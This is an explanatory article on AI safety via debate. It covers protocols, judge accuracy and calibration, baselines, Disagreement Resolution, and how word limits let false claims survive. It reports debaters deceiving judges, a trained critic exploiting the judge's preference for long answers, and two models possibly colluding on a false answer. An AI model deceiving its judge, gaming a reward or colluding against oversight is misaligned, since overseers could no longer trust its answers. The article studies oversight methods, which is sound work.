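# How debate format and time limits affect whether judges reach the truth

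## What a judged debate is and how its accuracy is measured

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge might reach a correct verdict on a question too hard to answer unaided. Developers could then use the verdicts as the reward in training. "Multi-agent debate" is a different technique in which several models discuss a problem and vote on it, with no outside judge.

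### The game and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version as a game in five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so each agent aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

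The suggested instruction for the judge in step 4 is to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The agents debate during training, but a user of the finished system needs only the answer from step 2. The theory is that an agent with long practice against a strong opponent will open with an answer that can survive attack.

In one example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska.

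All the possible arguments and replies in a debate form a branching tree. The debate can be short because it follows a single path through that tree, whereas people planning a real trip would discuss beaches, prices and the weather in February. When both debaters are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game of Go between professionals lets an amateur guess which of them is better. A theorem from complexity theory gives this idea some formal support for idealised debaters and judges.

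Whether debate leads judges to the truth then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, the dishonest debater (the one defending the incorrect answer) gets caught, and agents that learn to win should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical, and it may be true in some settings and false in others, depending partly on the debate's rules. For example, a lie that takes one sentence to state and forty to refute may lose when each side has a hundred sentences but win when each side has ten.

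An experiment in "AI safety via debate" shows how much a debate's rules can affect its accuracy. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the dishonest player could change its false digit during the game and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest player won 74.4%, a drop of 14.5 percentage points. With only four pixels, the same rule change lowered the honest player's win rate by 25.5 points, from 85.2% to 59.7%. This was a toy problem in which the players could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the percentages are weak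 evidence about debates conducted in words.

The pace of a debate may matter too. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web summary for general readers, describes informal games in which people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The honest player tended to win. The organisers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct.

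The full set of rules for a debate is its protocol. It has five parts that bear on whether the true answer wins:

- the question, which may have two candidate answers or many, and on which the debaters may choose a side or receive one;
- the budget, meaning the words, turns or reading minutes that the rules allow;
- the turn order, including whether the debaters speak at once or in sequence and whether the judge may put questions;
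- the verdict, which may be a choice of one answer or a credence, that is, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1;
- the reward, which may depend only on winning or may vary with the judge's credence.

Experimenters have set these parts differently. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave each debater three turns of at most 150 words, with both sides speaking at once. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed 750 characters a turn and let the judge decide when to stop.

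### Accuracy, calibration and honest play

A protocol is truth-tracking to the degree that judges choose the correct answer because it is correct. Researchers mean at least three things by "truth-tracking", and a protocol can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure is the judge's accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues calculate it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side is more skilled at arguing. Accuracy may change with a different judge or pair of debaters.

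Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Michael and colleagues grouped their judges' final confidence levels into bands ten percentage points wide and compared each band with the share of correct verdicts in it. The average gap was 0.11 after debates between humans and 0.17 after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In every condition, the judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without giving any information about which answer is correct. This happens if the judge answers "50%" to every two-answer question and the first and second answers are correct equally often.

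The Brier score reflects both calibration and how informative the credences are. It is the squared difference between the stated credence and the outcome, averaged over many answers, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a judge who states 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A judge who states 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A judge who states 1 scores 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an expected score of 0.30. The judges who state 0.7 and 1 have the same accuracy because they pick the same answer, but the judge who states 1 has a worse expected Brier score than even the judge who states 0.5.

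More generally, if the answer is right with probability *p* and the judge states *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the matter is, and the judge can't change it. The second is the loss added by misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A score is called strictly proper if, like this one, it gives a judge the best expected result only for reporting an honest credence.

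Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by another strictly proper score, the base-2 logarithm of the judge's credence in the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the session. A judge who says 50% at the outset and stops there scores −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges in those consultancies were right 74% of the time, but with the penalty for length, they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the outset and stopping there.

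Whether honesty is the winning strategy for debaters trained to win is a separate question. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state the condition in terms of an equilibrium, where each debater is already playing its best response to the other. At equilibrium, no dishonest answer should earn a debater more reward than an honest one. They add that this must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, because otherwise training could not reach the equilibrium.

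High accuracy does not show that honesty is a debater's best strategy. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates between two ordinary chat models and decides 90 correctly, mostly because the dishonest side argues badly. The judge believes any claim that comes with a neat table of figures, and the word limit leaves no room to check one, but neither model has learned to exploit this. A developer then trains both models to win. Both learn to produce tables, but invented figures can be neater than real ones, and the dishonest side wins 60 of the next 100 debates. Since the judge and the rules have not changed, lying was already the better strategy when accuracy was 90%, but the debaters had not yet discovered it.

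Judges in some early experiments appear to have done well partly because the liars were poor. When GPT-4 served as the lone consultant for Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. Skilled human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived their judges in 40% of cases. The same researchers acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that developers had already tuned their debater models for honesty, which may have hampered the dishonest side. They treat accuracy without training as a proxy for what they want to know, but it can be a poor one. In preliminary training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking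 in RLAIF*, a critic with no word limit learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring agents' incentives directly. Its "agent score difference" is the reward an agent gets for arguing the true answer minus the reward it gets for arguing the false one. A positive score means the agent has an incentive to argue for the truth. This seems a better target than accuracy, but like accuracy, it describes only the agents tested, and further training might reverse it.

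### Baselines

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge would have been without the debate. The simplest baseline is a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and for the incorrect one the other half, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of the common practice of training models on human ratings, where a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. In their experiment, judges were 84% accurate with human debate and 74% accurate with human consultancy.

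A protocol can beat consultancy and still be no better than letting the judge decide alone. For example, a judge might get 70 questions in 100 right alone. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always gave in would score 50, and this judge might give in often enough to score 60. In a debate, the two sides' efforts partly cancel, so the judge might score 70 again, which is ten points better than with a consultant but no better than alone.

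Three studies allow both comparisons. Khan and colleagues tested unaided judging as a separate condition, while the other two studies asked the same judges before and after they saw the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments.

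| Study and judges | Consultancy: accuracy without and with it (%) | Debate: accuracy without and with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, humans | 60, 78 | 60, 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48, 54 | 48, 76 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, humans | 61.4, 60.0 | 63.2, 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, humans | 51.3, 48.8 | 41.3, 57.6 |

The large gains in the first two rows come from a task in which the debaters could read and quote the story that the questions were about, but the judge could not read it. Unaided judges were close to guessing, so almost any exposure to the text would help. In the COVID-19 study, judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only about seven points more accurate than they had been before the debate. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false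 general belief about the topic. They report a larger gain of 16 points, but accuracy started below chance and ended at 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate may not make the judge more accurate than judging alone. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks and found them more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They note that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half the time. On tasks where no source text was hidden from the judge, debate had a small advantage over the unaided judge or none. Debate may even make a strong judge less accurate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that falls just short of the usual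 threshold for statistical significance.

Consultancy also differs from the way people use AI systems, which may make the comparison too favorable to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. A deployed model, however, is normally right more than half the time. Some experimenters therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer to defend. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, consultants picked correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges tended to believe them whether or not they were right. In the corresponding form of debate, judges caught many more of the wrong picks but also doubted more of the right ones.

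When the model is usually right, a judge can score well by always agreeing with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Confirmation bias* that a protocol should have to outperform simple deference to the model. They told human participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always, and found no overall advantage for the two simple forms of assistance they tried. One of these, showing people arguments for both answers, did help when the model was wrong. It resembles another baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this baseline to isolate the value of rebuttal.

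A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 84% of the time has an accuracy of 84% but has caught no errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore replaced accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. In their debates, a model defended its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because the judges stopped endorsing wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

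## Two-answer questions and assigned sides

Many debate experiments combine four rules, but a protocol can keep some of them and drop the rest:

- A binary claim is a statement that is either true or false. One debater defends it (X), the other denies it (not-X), and exactly one of them is right.
- A binary verdict names a winner instead of giving a credence.
- An assigned side is an answer that a debater has to defend whether or not it believes it.
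- A zero-sum reward makes one debater's gain the other's loss.

The vacation debate of Irving and colleagues has a binary verdict and a zero-sum reward, but the question has countless answers and each debater picks its own. They also consider letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other its negative, which keeps the reward zero-sum without a binary verdict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned sides on multiple-choice reading questions. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as the best distractor. The two answers exclude each other, but neither is just the denial of the other. The coding and logic debates in *When does debate help a weak judge?* have a binary claim but no assigned sides, because the critic may agree that a solution is correct.

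### Why neither debater gains by conceding

The usual complaint about these rules is that they discourage nuance, meaning the qualifications and admissions that an accurate answer often needs. The argument has four steps:

1. A debater's reward rises with the judge's credence in its own side.
2. Conceding a point lowers that credence.
3. A debater trained to maximise its reward therefore learns not to concede, and so does its opponent.
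4. The judge hears two overstated cases, and nobody offers the qualified answer that may be the correct one.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give a formal argument with a similar conclusion. They treat debate as "cheap talk", a game in which the debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict and not on the messages they send. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the judge ignores them, so neither debater can gain by being more informative. The judge then makes exactly as many errors as without the debate. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other experimenters have found informative debates. The argument also matters less where debaters can show the judge something checkable, such as a genuine quotation, because that is harder for a liar to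 produce.

Step 1 depends on the other rules. If debaters choose their answers, one that sees the true answer can open with it, which is why Irving and colleagues say that "no one is forced to lie" in their game. After the opening statements, though, the debater can't change its answer.

A binary verdict also gives a losing debater a reason to gamble. Suppose the judge's credence in a debater's side is 30%, and the judge will pick whichever side ends above 50%. The debater can make a wild claim that has a 20% chance of raising that credence to 60% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 10%. The claim lowers the average credence from 30% to 20% (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10) but raises the chance of winning from zero to 20%. The debater should therefore make the claim if it is rewarded for winning, but not if its reward depends on the judge's credence. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player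 who is behind and starts a large fight, and they suggest graded scores as a remedy.

Step 2 is not always true, because a concession can make the debater more credible. Suppose the judge would put 80% on a debater's side if the debater were reliable and 50% if it were not, and thinks both equally likely. The judge's credence in that side is then 65%. The debater now admits that one of its minor points was wrong. Losing the point lowers the credence by 5 percentage points, but the admission raises the judge's probability that the debater is reliable from 50% to 80%. The credence therefore rises to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 69%.

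A dishonest debater can also concede minor points to seem credible, and can even plant a trivial error in order to admit it. If honest and dishonest debaters concede equally readily, the judge can't use concessions to tell who is more reliable. No gain in credibility can make up for conceding the main claim, since that loses the debate.

The original rules penalize conceding more than ordinary argument does. Irving and colleagues hold that, to win, a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent has given several. They need this rule because a short debate can't examine every argument, but it means that a debater loses if it admits one of its arguments is flawed. They answer that they are describing fully trained debaters, which would use the best arguments from the start. On this view, a debater should include any nuance in its opening statement,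 so that it has no need to qualify its claim later. In *Writeup*, an account of debates that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues chose a softer rule that lets a debater concede a single objection and continue.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if neither debater ever admits a weakness, each has good reason to point out the other's, so the judge may still hear most of the qualifications. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael answered the worry that debaters will learn to lie or manipulate by pointing to the other debater, who can expose the problem, and to norms that the judge enforces, such as accepting arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith. Irving and colleagues would likewise have the judge punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered.

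This reply seems right about plain falsehoods if the opponent can find them and has room to explain them. It is less convincing for exaggerations. If X holds in most cases, the debater arguing against X gains by overstating how common the exceptions are. The judge then has to find the truth somewhere between two exaggerations, and it may not lie in the middle.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the available evidence makes it 70% likely that a new type of bridge will last fifty years. One debater has to argue that it will and the other that it won't. The judge may still arrive at 70% by weighing both sides' evidence well, but a binary verdict doesn't record that estimate. A judge who picks the more likely answer says "yes" whether the claim is 51% or 99% likely, so training a model on those verdicts gives it no incentive to distinguish the two cases.

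A true-or-false claim can express uncertainty, so the binary format isn't what causes the trouble here. "This claim is at least 50% likely" is either true or false, and four such questions, each halving the remaining range, would narrow a probability to a band about six percentage points wide (100 ÷ 2⁴). The answers would be hard to judge, though, because whether the bridge stands or falls won't show whether the right figure was 60% or 70%. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it.

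The second case is a question whose answer is "it depends", such as whether lockdowns hurt the economy during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026), Scott Alexander answers that certain kinds of lockdown hurt certain economic indicators in certain situations, compared with what would otherwise have happened. If one debater must argue "yes" and the other "no", neither is defending the correct answer, and it is unclear which one to call honest.

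Barnes and colleagues met this problem even in physics puzzles. Several questions looked promising until the team tried to write dishonest arguments and found a reasonable case for a different answer. They then changed the question until only one answer was correct. That may work for an experimenter who knows the subject, but a developer who uses debate because nobody knows the answer may not notice that the question needs changing. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments or where it is unclear which answer is correct.

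Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater answer that the question can't be settled, and rewarding this answer if the debater can justify it. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues also describe a case in which this answer can be tested exactly. Two debaters have 100 moves to establish who wins a board game, and Alice says the game will take longer than that. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted Alice. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the question was too hard for the debate to settle.

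The judge has to be strict about claims of uncertainty, because debate becomes useless if a debater can always win by saying that nothing is certain. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly, but they might miss a case where a debater answered confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance. The proposal also requires that debaters choose their own answers, since a debater assigned "yes" can't say "it depends".

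In the third case, both answers are wrong, which can happen when the choice is between X and Y but not when it is between X and not-X. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Elasky and Nakasako describe having two instances of GPT-5 each write a solution to a coding problem and argue over the solutions before a judge. The judge endorsed 30% of the incorrect solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after double consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, only 11% of the judge's verdicts after a debate were correct. One likely reason is that a debate leads the judge to compare the solutions with each other instead of checking whether either of them works.

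Two wrong answers are also a problem for training. Barnes and colleagues tell their judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. They argue that the judge's mistakes when both debaters lie don't matter in theory, because they don't change which strategy is best. In practice, a model that is still learning may often face another model that is also wrong. If the judge doesn't reliably prefer the less dishonest of the two, neither learns to be more honest. A commenter on their account was more hopeful, arguing that if many debates end when someone is caught lying, the more blatant liar should tend to be caught first. Michael describes the problem in a talk as underexplored and expects it to be solvable, but perhaps only with a great deal of human feedback.

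### Debating X against Y and choosing sides

Despite that danger, setting X against Y has an advantage over setting X against not-X, because the debater who defends Y has to commit to a claim that the opponent can attack. A debater who defends only not-X can win by raising any kind of doubt about X. In the digit-recognition experiment by Irving and colleagues, the dishonest player did worse when it named a false digit in advance, which is consistent with this.

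The choice of Y matters, however. In the same experiment, most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, because a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. An experimenter who assigns an implausible wrong answer will therefore make debate look more accurate than it is. In the comments on the work of Barnes and colleagues, one reader proposed using debates between arbitrary propositions to find out which is likelier, and a reply confirmed that their rules allowed this. But beating Y shows only that X is better than Y. Finding the best of ten answers in a knockout tournament would take nine debates, and the winner might still be wrong.

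When debaters choose which answer to defend, a capable model doesn't have to argue for one it can see is false. But free choice also encourages the judge to defer, because a capable model usually picks the right answer. With one pair of Claude Opus models in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge in consultancy agreed with the consultant every time and was right 60.8% of the time. A critic who is free to disagree can keep the judge from deferring, but if the critic agrees with a wrong answer, nobody argues for the right one.

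### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop fixed positions altogether. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps people to settle a dispute themselves. Two expert models first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they discuss it for up to five turns. In each turn, both experts do the following:

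1. Identify the crux, meaning the premise, inference or smaller question on which the disagreement turns.
2. Revise their confidence in the two answers.
3. Keep their own answer or adopt the other expert's.
4. Write a new argument.

The discussion ends when the experts agree or the turns run out. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The experiment used difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which the two experts disagreed and one of them was right. They compared the new protocol with a judge working alone, with double consultancy and with a five-round debate in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

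| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a fairly weak baseline, since it did no better than chance. Exactly one of the two experts was right on each question, so a judge picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%. A judge who always sided with the stronger expert would have scored 64.6% without any discussion.

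That last figure could mean that the weaker expert simply gave in to the stronger one. To check this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller set of questions in which each expert started out right about half the time, so that deferring to one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. It scored 66% to 77% on GPQA and 60% to 67% on SuperGPQA, so the discussion did help to find the truth on those questions. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 34% to 52%, which is no better than chance and sometimes much worse.

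The judge had little to do with any of this. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each collection, and GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The accuracy of the protocol is therefore roughly

*P*(agreement on the right answer) + *q* × *P*(no agreement),

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of an unresolved dispute. When almost every discussion ends in agreement, the second term is close to zero and the judge's ability hardly matters. This is useful if the judge is weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate was about three points better with stronger ones.

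It also means that the judge can't correct the experts when they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The overall accuracy of 62.1% implies that this happened on more than a third of the questions. GPT-4o switched especially often. It adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its moves, and about two-fifths of those switches were from a right answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion removed disagreements that the judges could have used. Judges scored about 38% after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had discussed the questions until they agreed, and about 57% after reading their separate arguments.

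Jiang and colleagues prove that their protocol beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts are well enough calibrated, but the calibration requirement is strict. The proof guarantees agreement on the right answer in at least a share 1 − 8*β* of cases, where *β* is the worse expert's Brier score, so guaranteeing even half requires a *β* of at most 0.0625. The lowest score they report for any expert on any type of move is 0.068, and the scores for moves that ended on a wrong answer were above 0.4. The theorem therefore can't explain the experimental results.

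### Shared errors and collusion

Cooperating experts can't correct an error that both of them make at the start. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure this problem, because it kept only questions on which one expert was right. Chen and colleagues tested how well pairs of models could find mistakes in another model's work, and calculated what would happen if each pair reached the right answer whenever either member had it. This would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. Both models made the remaining errors, so even an ideal discussion wouldn't correct them. The reductions were larger for models from different companies, which is an argument against using two copies of the same model as cooperating experts.

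Chen and colleagues compared assigned-side debate with a protocol that rewards agreement and a collaborative one that asks the models to add missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points. On a 100-point measure that gives most weight to catching errors, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.1 when they competed, 82.1 when they sought agreement and 83.5 when they collaborated. The better of the two models scored 81.0 alone. Competition clearly lowered the score, but collaboration added only 2.5 points to the better model's score, and when a weaker model replaced Llama, the pair scored slightly below GPT-4o mini alone. One of the debaters also served as the judge, so the tests don't show whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models.

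Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition. The proof compares the best equilibrium of the collaborative game with the worst equilibrium of the competitive one. It also assumes that the collaborating models' objective is to inform the judge, which is the main point in dispute.

Jiang and colleagues similarly assume that their experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and their own protocol, Disagreement Resolution, are about equally vulnerable to a dishonest model, but Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable. A dishonest model in a debate still faces an opponent that gains by exposing it, whereas two dishonest models in Disagreement Resolution could agree on a false answer, which the judge would almost certainly accept. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for this reason. Since nobody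 can specify in advance what honesty looks like, two agents rewarded jointly for appearing honest could coordinate on consistent lies. Jiang and colleagues did not train their models with the protocol, so their results can't show whether training would produce this behaviour.

People have tried or proposed similar formats for human debates. Boeree (2026), in *Anti-Debate*, describes an event at which Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball first debated AI regulation in the usual way, then had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own arguments and look for a synthesis. tsvibt (2023), in *Better debates*, suggests doing without sides, votes or even a fixed proposition. One commenter there suggests having the audience vote on how well each person presented a position, so that a speaker who changed sides halfway through could still earn credit. These formats directly address the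 incentive against conceding, but they are only illustrations, since Boeree calls the event experimental and tsvibt describes the suggestions as untested.

### Disputes that don't divide into separate claims

Whether the debaters compete or cooperate, these protocols are designed to narrow a disagreement to something a judge can check. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that real disputes rarely work this way. The post criticizes argument mapping, in which people diagram a dispute's premises and conclusions to find the faulty link. Even if everyone accepts that lockdowns hurt the economy, they can't tell whether a lockdown is a bad idea until someone has estimated the damage, added the other harms, compared the total with the benefits of a specific proposal and decided how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil-rights grounds may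 then say that the whole calculation is irrelevant.

Alexander also recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. Its best explanation was that some people put great weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly. Neither group had relied on a factual error or a fallacy.

Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, replies that a proper map would include all those further questions, each with its own evidence and objections. Joyce runs the Society Library, a non-profit that mapped the dispute over California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, took about 8,000 hours of research and remains unfinished. Joyce says such maps are for people who need to understand an issue, such as a council member before a vote,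 and agrees that they won't settle a quarrel between two opponents. This is a fair defence of maps as reference works, but it doesn't help a judge who has to reach a verdict after a few short speeches. Joyce also accepts that real disagreements usually depend on how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They suggest that one debater summarise how all the evidence adds up, and that the other challenge whichever part of the summary is wrong. If the summary is a list of costs and benefits with a total, the opponent can point to a false entry and the judge can check it. They say this works when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. If two people accept every entry on the list but disagree about how much liberty is worth, neither debater can point to a false entry.

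## Why a false claim can cost less to make than to refute

Even when a dispute turns on something the judge can check, the honest debater needs enough room to show it. A false claim may take one sentence, while explaining what is wrong with it takes a paragraph. How much this matters depends on what the protocol limits, and four limits are easy to confuse:

| Limit | What it caps | How a false claim can survive |
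|---|---|---|
| Words | The text each debater may write | The honest debater runs out of space |
| Rounds | The number of replies | The debate ends before it reaches the faulty step |
| Judge's time | How much the judge reads or checks | The judge decides before reaching the rebuttal |
| Computation | How much work the debaters can do | The honest debater can't find the error |

A protocol can be strict about one of these limits and generous about another. For example, it could let each debater write a book-length argument but have the judge read only one page of it. Limits also have side effects, such as ambiguity when debaters compress an argument into a few hundred characters.

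### Six claims and two rebuttals

Suppose each side has 120 words. The dishonest debater makes six false claims of 20 words each. The honest debater needs 60 words to refute each claim, so it can refute only two and leaves four unanswered.

Suppose a false claim takes 20 words to make and 60 words to refute. If each debater has 120 words, the dishonest debater can make six claims and the honest debater can refute two. If unanswered claims stand, the dishonest debater wins with the remaining four. Raising the limit to 240 words each doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can then make twelve claims and the honest debater can refute only four, leaving eight. Two-thirds of the claims survive at any limit that is the same for both debaters. To answer every claim, the honest debater would need three times as many words as its opponent.

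If one proven falsehood decides the debate, the honest debater wins with a single rebuttal and has 60 words left over. The budget then has to cover only that rebuttal, so 60 words are enough but 50 are not.

Letting one falsehood decide the debate also discourages both debaters from making many claims. If each of an honest debater's claims has a 95% chance of being right, six independent claims have only a 74% chance of all being right (0.95⁶). But the judge has to ignore slips that don't affect the conclusion, or the dishonest debater will win by pointing out that a figure of 40 should have been 43. The dishonest debater can also dispute the rebuttal, so the debate has to be long enough for the whole chain of replies.

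### Spreading and the Gish gallop

Competitive debating often follows the rule that unanswered claims stand. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handbook for student tournaments, judges treat a "dropped" argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it. The rule is meant to keep judges' own opinions from deciding the round, since students choose neither their topic nor their side. But it also rewards "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading"), talking too fast for the other team to answer everything. Spreading dominated the American school circuit in the 1990s. Its defenders argue that speed allows more depth, while the founders of a newer format, public forum debate, wanted to slow speakers down.

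AI debate also uses the rule that an unanswered argument counts as conceded. The judging instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) include it and require debaters to answer every major opposing argument. They also penalise debaters who add new arguments without engaging with the opponent's, which partly offsets the incentive to make more arguments than an opponent can answer. Language models don't have to speak, so only the word limit restricts how many arguments they can make.

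Outside tournaments, the best-known version of the tactic is the Gish gallop. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) named it after the creationist Duane Gish, who debated biologists in front of large audiences. According to NCSE, the science-education group Scott once led, she defined it in 2023 as presenting so much information, accurate or not, that the opponent can't refute it "in the time available".

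In one of Scott's examples, a creationist quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as saying that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. This takes one sentence, but the biologist then has to explain that Gould was disputing the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a famous name wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Even if the biologist answers several such points, the audience may go home thinking about one that went unanswered.

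Scott recommends replacing speeches of 45 minutes or more with short exchanges on one narrow topic. The creationist speaks for ten minutes, the biologist replies for five, and the creationist has two minutes to respond. The two then swap roles for the next topic. This format is probably fairer because the claims all concern one subject and an answer follows soon after. Equal time can't be the reason, since the biologist has five minutes on the first topic and the creationist has twelve.

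Scott's advice is based on experience rather than measurement. She also reports that most of the audience was usually there to support the creationist, so it is hard to know how much the format contributed to the creationists' success.

### Attacking a single flaw

Irving and colleagues rely on the rule that one proven falsehood decides the debate. The refuter attacks the weakest point it can find, and the rest of the debate covers only that branch of the argument.

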